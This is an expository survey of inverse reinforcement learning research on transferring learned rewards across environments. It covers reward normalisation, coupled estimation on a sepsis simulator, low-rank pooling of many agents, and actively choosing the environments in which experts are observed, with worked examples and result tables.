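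*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a simple way to find it. The learner estimates the expert's policy π and computes Q(s, a), the discounted total of log π for an agent that takes a now and the anchor action a₀ at every later step. The reward is then

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀).

This reward always reproduces the expert's behaviour in the source environment, even if the anchor's true reward isn't zero. Elsewhere it may not.

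Suppose a woman can open a shop at a cost of 10 or stay out of business at no cost. A year later she can keep trading, which is worth 12 in total, or close and sell her equipment for 10. With γ = 0.9, she values next year's 10 at 9 today. An observer who doesn't know about the equipment sets the reward for being out of business to zero in both years. Closing is then worth 0 instead of 10, and trading is worth 2 instead of 12. To fit her behaviour, the observer has to lower the cost of opening from 10 to 1, because the later rewards no longer include the equipment's resale value, which is worth 9 today.

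The table shows how often a maximum-entropy owner opens the shop under each reward.

| Situation | True reward | Selling set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 71% | 71% |
| The town pays 1 towards opening | 87% | 87% |
| The town pays half the cost of opening | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| One shop in five burns down before trading starts | 22% | 63% |

The fixed grant is harmless because it adds the same amount to both rewards and the shaping still cancels. Half the cost of opening is 5 under the true reward but only 0.5 under the normalised one. The fires cause the largest discrepancy because the normalised reward includes 9 for the owner's equipment when she opens, and this isn't deducted if the equipment burns.

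So some predictions can be correct even if the normalisation is false, and economists study which ones. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues did this in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (2021). *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) places their paper in a growing literature on whether the data determine a prediction, even where they don't determine the model behind it. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) also cites a 2026 follow-up by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues.

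*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the normalisation does not affect comparisons between policies while the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. It matters when either changes, which is when people want to transfer a reward.

Data can sometimes replace the convention. If a hospital has records of how patients in each state fared on average under standard care, an observer can require the reward for standard care to match those outcomes. In the shop example, a price list for used equipment would serve the same purpose.

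### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Fixing a normalisation makes transfer a statistical problem with a definite answer. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to solve it when the learner has expert demonstrations from the source environment and transitions without rewards from the target environment.

The obvious modular method solves one equation for the source reward, then plugs the result into a second equation for the values of actions in the target. Any error left over from the first equation becomes an error in the target's reward. The *coupled* method solves both equations at once, which in effect adds a correction for the leftover error.

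As a one-variable example of the correction, suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10, but the fitting stops at q = 9. The right-hand side is then 9.1, so the equation is off by 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by 1 − 0.9 gives 1, the amount missing from q. In the real problem, the same calculation removes the leading effect of incomplete fitting. It can't remove errors in the estimated dynamics, because it uses those estimates.

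Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a sepsis treatment simulator that has 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. They changed how patients respond to treatment in the target, and used "no treatment" as the anchor. The learners had 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. In the table, the weight on randomness is the size of the bonus for random actions in the target, and the value error is the average squared error in the estimated state values.

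| Weight on randomness | Value error, modular | Value error, coupled | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

Coupling reduced the value error by about 90 per cent but the regret by only 1 to 4 per cent. An agent's choices depend on the differences in value between actions, so an error that affects all the actions in a state equally does not change the policy. The coupled method is therefore much more useful for forecasting how well patients will do than for choosing their treatment.

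The theoretical guarantees are weak because they improve slowly with more data. The bound on the squared value error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, and the bound on regret as one over the fourth root, so cutting the guaranteed regret to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. Hao and colleagues also say that coupling won't give better results in every finite sample, because it has to solve a larger problem.

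Regret here is relative to the *normalised* reward. If leaving a patient untreated does harm that varies with the patient's condition, as selling the equipment had a real value, neither method will detect that harm, however much data it has.

### Pooling many agents in one environment

A single agent may also leave much of the environment unvisited. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) fill the gaps with data from other agents, whose rewards may differ. They assume that the agents' policies have *low rank*, meaning that each agent's log-odds of choosing one action over another are a weighted sum of a few shared patterns, with weights specific to that agent.

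Suppose there is one shared pattern, and Anna's log-odds of taking the motorway at one junction are 2 while Ben's are 1. Anna's weight is then twice Ben's. At another junction, which only Ben has visited, his log-odds are 0.5, so Anna's should be 1, and she would take the motorway 73 per cent of the time. If there are several patterns, the visitors to each state must have tastes different enough to reveal every pattern, so even a thousand visitors with identical tastes would not be enough.

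Tran and colleagues tested this condition by deleting data. In certain states, they removed observations from the agents who revealed most about one pattern. For comparison, they removed the same number of observations from other states without targeting a pattern. The error in the targeted pattern rose steadily as they deleted more data, and it rose more than the error in the comparison states, so the loss of variety increased the error beyond the effect of having less data.

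They then learned rewards for 128 agents from 500 decisions each. The table shows the correlation between the learned and true rewards in states that the agent had not visited but other agents had.

| Simulated task | Low rank | Each agent separately | Agents grouped into four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Maze with four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender system | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

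The low-rank method is also fast, because it solves for a reward once per pattern instead of once per agent. Increasing the number of agents from 8 to 128 multiplied the running time by only about 1.8. This speed relies on an approximation that the paper's guarantees do not cover, although the approximation made little difference to the rewards in the paper's tests.

Tran and colleagues tested transfer only in the recommender system. They increasingly withheld each user's favourite genre, which pushed users into states they had rarely visited. For every extra 10 per cent of time in such states, the two methods that treat users separately lost about 17 percentage points of the achievable reward, while the low-rank method showed no clear loss. The users were simulated and their rewards came from four hidden preferences, so the low-rank assumption had a good chance of being roughly right, and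 it may fit real users less well.

Pooling lets the observer predict how Anna would act at a junction she has never visited, but it doesn't identify which of the rewards that fit her behaviour is the true one. Tran and colleagues use a normalisation to choose among those rewards, and they assume that the same normalisation holds for every agent. If all the shop owners in a town could sell their equipment, data from a thousand of them would give the same wrong forecast for the fires as data from one.

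Demonstrators who share a single reward can narrow the choice further. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator is imperfect but has a known limit on how far it falls short of the best possible total reward. They scale rewards to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, and keep only those under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. A new demonstrator is guaranteed to shrink this set if it spends a share α of its time on pairs that nobody had visited before, and its limit is below α divided by the number of pairs visited so far. With α = 0.1 and 50 visited pairs, the guarantee requires a limit below 0.002.

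Adding more demonstrators in the same environment cannot reveal potential shaping, because shaping does not change how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. A single demonstrator in a well-chosen second environment might reveal it.

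## Choosing the environments in which the expert is watched

An experimenter can often choose the environment in which the expert acts. For example, a psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze between runs. In *active* IRL, the learner picks the environment for each new demonstration based on the earlier ones, so that a few demonstrations yield a reward that transfers to new environments. Test suites such as MAGICAL also vary the environment, but only after learning has finished.

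### Halving the range

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who has the same preferences across many tasks, such as fetching coffee and driving to work. In each task she maximises θ + R, where θ is her own reward for each state, which the learner does not know, and R is a task reward that the learner does know.

A learner that can choose any tasks needs very few. It sets aside one reference state with a reward of 0. In every other state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state. If she stays in state s, the total reward there, θ(s) + R(s), is at least 0, and if she leaves, it is at most 0. The learner therefore finds out whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s), and it chooses R(s) in the next task to halve the remaining range. If θ(s) is between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine it to within 0.01, since 1/2⁷ is about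 0.008. The number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration gives one comparison for every state. This assumes that a demonstration shows what she would do from every state, and that she never makes a mistake.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that changing the dynamics alone is enough to find the relative rewards of different states. Their learner finds the expert's best and worst states by letting her choose between pairs of states. In each remaining state, it offers her a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose the worst state is worth 0 to her, the best is worth 10, and she is in a state worth 3. She accepts the gamble if the chance of reaching the best state is above 30 per cent and refuses it if the chance is below that. The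 learner can locate this threshold, and so the state's value, by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. It cannot find the scale of the rewards, because an expert who never errs behaves identically if all her rewards double.

Amin and Singh also considered a learner with a limited choice of environments, since no real maze can move a mouse from one corner to the opposite one in a single step. The learner keeps track of all the rewards that fit the behaviour so far, and picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of them. This rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. They tested an approximate version in simulated 10-by-10 mazes where the learner could only add walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest 0. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward was 0.27 with this rule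 and 0.97 with the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. With a single maze, it was above 5 at best.

Amin and colleagues also asked what happens if the learner has no say in the tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates only if the policy falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still possible and acts on the reward at its centre. Every correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. With d unknown reward values, it makes at most

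2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,570. In the worst case, no learner can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

This bound limits the learner's mistakes but does not limit the error in its estimate of the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, while the reward remains as uncertain as it was on the first day.

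### Where the current estimate would lose most

Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments by regret. Their learner holds a belief P(R) over possible rewards. The expected regret of a policy π in environment T is

Σ P(R) × [best total under R in T − total of π under R in T],

summed over the rewards R. For each environment on offer, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected regret, then picks the environment where even that policy has the highest.

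An example from Kleine Buening and colleagues has two candidate rewards, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and γ = 0.9. In one maze, the learner's best policy reaches a goal in six steps whichever reward is true, so its expected regret is zero and a demonstration there would be a waste. In another maze, the policy still does as well as possible if the second reward is true, but earns nothing if the first is true, when a goal was available 12 steps away. The expected regret is 0.3 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.085, so the learner asks for a demonstration in the second maze. (The slides print 0.06, which doesn't match their own formula.)

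Kleine Buening and colleagues first tried this in small mazes with three goals worth 1 and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could move the obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations per maze. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that watched one fixed maze found only the nearest goal, because the expert never went to the others. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three goals, and some blocked the expert completely.

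For larger problems, the researchers extended AIRL to several environments that share one state-only reward but each have their own shaping term. The learner also fits a separate reward to each environment's demonstrations and uses these rewards in place of the belief. This substitute is crude, because the learner cannot look for mistakes that none of the separate rewards would reveal.

The researchers built 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing, by adding walls to a continuous maze and by changing the gravity and bodies of simulated robots. Each method received 50 demonstrations. The methods that learned from several environments used ten in the maze and five for each robot, always starting with the unmodified one. The researchers then froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them. The table gives average scores in the test environments, scaled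 so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 22 ± 0 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |

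On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the benefit came from watching the expert in several environments, and choosing those environments added nothing. Choosing seems to have helped in the maze and on Swimmer, but the differences are uncertain because there were only five runs in the maze and ten on each robot. Copying the expert failed on three tasks but beat every learned reward on Swimmer, where it also outscored the expert. The Swimmer experts were therefore some way from optimal, which makes that task a poor test of IRL.

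In random worlds with 50 states, the researchers varied how far the test dynamics departed from the original ones. Regret grew with this distance for every method, but it was lowest for the learner that saw demonstrations in chosen environments. That learner did slightly better than the fixed learner even in the original environment, where the fixed learner had seen all its demonstrations.

The method has no theoretical guarantee and requires a lot of computation. The number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds, and one run on a simulated robot took between half a day and a day.

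### How much an environment can reveal

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace regret with a measure of information that takes less computation and supports a guarantee. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ, and that the expert follows the maximum-causal-entropy model in tasks of fixed length. The learner knows how random the expert's behaviour is and knows the dynamics of every available environment.

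The information in an environment P is the matrix H_P of second derivatives of the expert's best achievable value with respect to the weights θ. The number vᵀH_P v measures how strongly her policy in P responds when the weights change in direction v.

When the expert's only choice is between two roads, with a weight of 1 on randomness, and v is a change in the reward of the first road, the information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she takes the first road. This is 0.25 if she takes each road half the time. If she takes the first road 99 per cent of the time, it is about 0.01, and an observer needs about 25 times as many trips to estimate the difference in reward between the roads equally well.

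Watching the expert gives no information about some directions in reward space. For example, if every toll in a town is on a bridge, we can't tell from the expert's routes how the penalty is divided between tolls and bridges. The same is true of changes to the reward by potential shaping, and of the rewards of states that nobody can reach.

Let H_k be the sum of the information from the first k rounds. What remains to be gained from an environment P is

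g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH_k v),

taken over the directions that at least one environment on offer reveals. After a start-up phase, the learner asks for its next demonstration wherever this ratio is largest.

Suppose the observer has collected 20 units of information about the combined penalty for tolls and bridges, but only 0.5 about how it divides between the two. Another trip in the first town would add 2 units about the combined penalty and none about the division, so the ratio of new to existing information about the combined penalty is 2/20 = 0.1. A trip in a second town, which has one free bridge, would add 0.2 units about the combined penalty and 0.1 about the division. The ratio for the division is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which is higher, so the observer goes to the second town even though a trip there yields much less information in total.

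Villin and colleagues prove that the same ratio limits regret, which in P is at most about g_k(P) times a factor that depends on the noise in the demonstrations but not on P. The current reward therefore has the weakest guarantee in the environment where demonstrations could still reveal the most.

The information an environment provides depends on what the expert does there, and so on the reward the learner is trying to find. The learner has to calculate this information from its current estimate of the reward, which is useless at first. It therefore begins with a *warm-up*, watching the expert in each environment in turn (a *round-robin*), and starts choosing environments only once the estimate is reliable.

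### A guarantee and its limits

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the regret in every environment on offer is at most of the order of

d* d_U / (nm),

apart from logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the environments reveal between them, and d* is a related number that also reflects noise in the demonstrations. Ten times as many demonstrations cut the bound to roughly a tenth.

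The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For a learner that keeps cycling through all the environments, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U, because the learner keeps returning to environments that provide no new information. With 1,000 environments and 20 directions, the bound is 50 times smaller for a learner that chooses its environments.

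For an environment that was not available during training, the bound has an extra term. This term is proportional to how strongly the best policy there responds to directions of the reward that none of the training environments reveals. For example, if every available town has tolls on all its bridges and nowhere else, the demonstrations cannot reveal how the reward divides between tolls and bridges. Only adding a new kind of town can reduce the term, so more demonstrations or a better order of visits will not help. When there is just one training environment, the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics controls the term, much as in the earlier bound for a single expert.

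The guarantee also requires a very long warm-up, because the number of demonstrations needed grows with the fourth power of the task's length. For the experiments, which used tasks of 100 steps and a weight of 1/20 on randomness, the proof requires at least millions of demonstrations. Villin and colleagues call this requirement conservative and set the warm-up to a third of the budget, or about 33 demonstrations. The theorem therefore suggests why the rule should work but doesn't cover the experiments.

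### Ten environments to learn from and a thousand to test on

The main experiment used random worlds with 20 states and five actions. The learner could choose among ten deterministic sets of dynamics and saw one demonstration in each of 100 rounds. Villin and colleagues then computed policies for 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics, in which actions had random results, and recorded the worst regret.

They built several kinds of training set. When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well. The table covers two kinds of set with more varied environments. In the uniformly diverse sets, rewards were meant to transfer about equally badly between any two environments. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, some environments were close to the rest and others were isolated. The table gives worst-case regret multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

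| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, active selection visited the environments about equally often, so it could hardly differ from a round-robin. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, it concentrated on environments that resembled many others and on the most isolated one, and its regret was about a third lower than the round-robin's. The theorem doesn't predict this advantage, because with 100 reward entries and only ten environments, the bound for active selection was no better than the bound for the round-robin.

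The version without a warm-up performed best, though it has no guarantee. On the training environments, regret was about 15 per cent higher with a warm-up lasting a third of the budget, and roughly three times as high with a round-robin throughout. Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may naturally begin with the environments that cover new directions, as the warm-up was meant to do.

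### When copying beats a learned reward

With both kinds of training set, behavioural cloning did better on the unseen dynamics than IRL with demonstrations from one environment. This contradicts the usual claim that rewards transfer better than policies, at least for a reward learned from one environment. The demonstrations leave part of such a reward undetermined, and a planner in a new environment relies on that part as much as on the rest, so its policy can be worse than copying what the expert did.

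The test also favoured copying. Villin and colleagues gave each action in each state its own random reward, so an action with a high reward in some state still had it there after the dynamics changed. In the world with the swapped actions, by contrast, all the reward came from where the actions led, and a copied policy received no reward.

Rewards learned from several environments beat the copied policy, but the margin depended on the environments. With the uniformly diverse sets, even a round-robin reduced the regret from 15.05 to 3.15. With the arbitrarily diverse sets, the round-robin was barely better than copying, and only the learners that chose their environments were clearly better. However, the copied policy had demonstrations from only one environment. RIME, a method that trains a single policy to imitate experts in several environments, had a regret of 4.91 with the uniformly diverse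 sets, close to that of the learned rewards, and 24.47 with the arbitrarily diverse sets.

All these figures describe the worst of 1,000 environments, so they don't show which method does best on average. They are also small in absolute terms. Active selection lost 0.13, while the bonus for randomness alone can be as much as 8 over an episode.

### Mazes with no way through

In the other experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid. The expert earned a different reward for waiting in each of three goal cells. The mazes ranged from almost empty to heavily walled, and in about a third of them the expert could not reach any goal.

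Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the worst-case regret that the round-robin reached with 100. By then, at least 80 of the mazes had supplied no demonstration, yet the reward worked about as well across all 100 as one learned from a demonstration in each. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the mazes before seeing any demonstrations. That worked worse than the round-robin, although in the random worlds it had been nearly as good as choosing as demonstrations came in.

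The learner often picked mazes that the expert could not solve. Under the maximum-entropy model, an expert who can move freely but cannot reach a goal wanders at random. From this, the learner can infer that no cell she can reach is worth more than any other, and so rule out all of them as reward locations at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, see it as an advantage that their rule avoids unsolvable environments, where every policy has almost the same value and regret is close to zero.

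Which view is right depends on the expert. A person in a maze with no way through might look around and then stop. A learner that assumed she would wander at random would wrongly infer that she likes waiting where she stopped, and would use that mistaken reward in every other maze.

### Real experts and larger worlds

The learner must also know how random the expert is. Assuming the wrong level of randomness in effect rescales the reward. Villin and colleagues prove that this adds an error that grows with the square of the mismatch and does not shrink with more demonstrations. But the proof covers only tiny mismatches, up to about one part in 200,000 with the settings of the experiments and a reward vector of length 1. The method does not cover an expert who always takes the best action.

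In the experiments, the features marked each state and action, so the reward was a table, and the environments were small enough to compute every policy exactly. Before each choice, the learner also had to compute a policy for every available environment, which would be slow with many large environments.

For larger problems, Villin and colleagues propose a neural network reward whose last layer is a weighted sum. The learner would treat the previous layer's outputs as features and measure information only about the final weights. That would keep the calculation manageable, but the learner could look for gaps only among the features the network had already formed. If the network gave toll bridges and free bridges the same features, no choice of final weights could give them different rewards, and the measure would give the learner no reason to visit a town with a free bridge.
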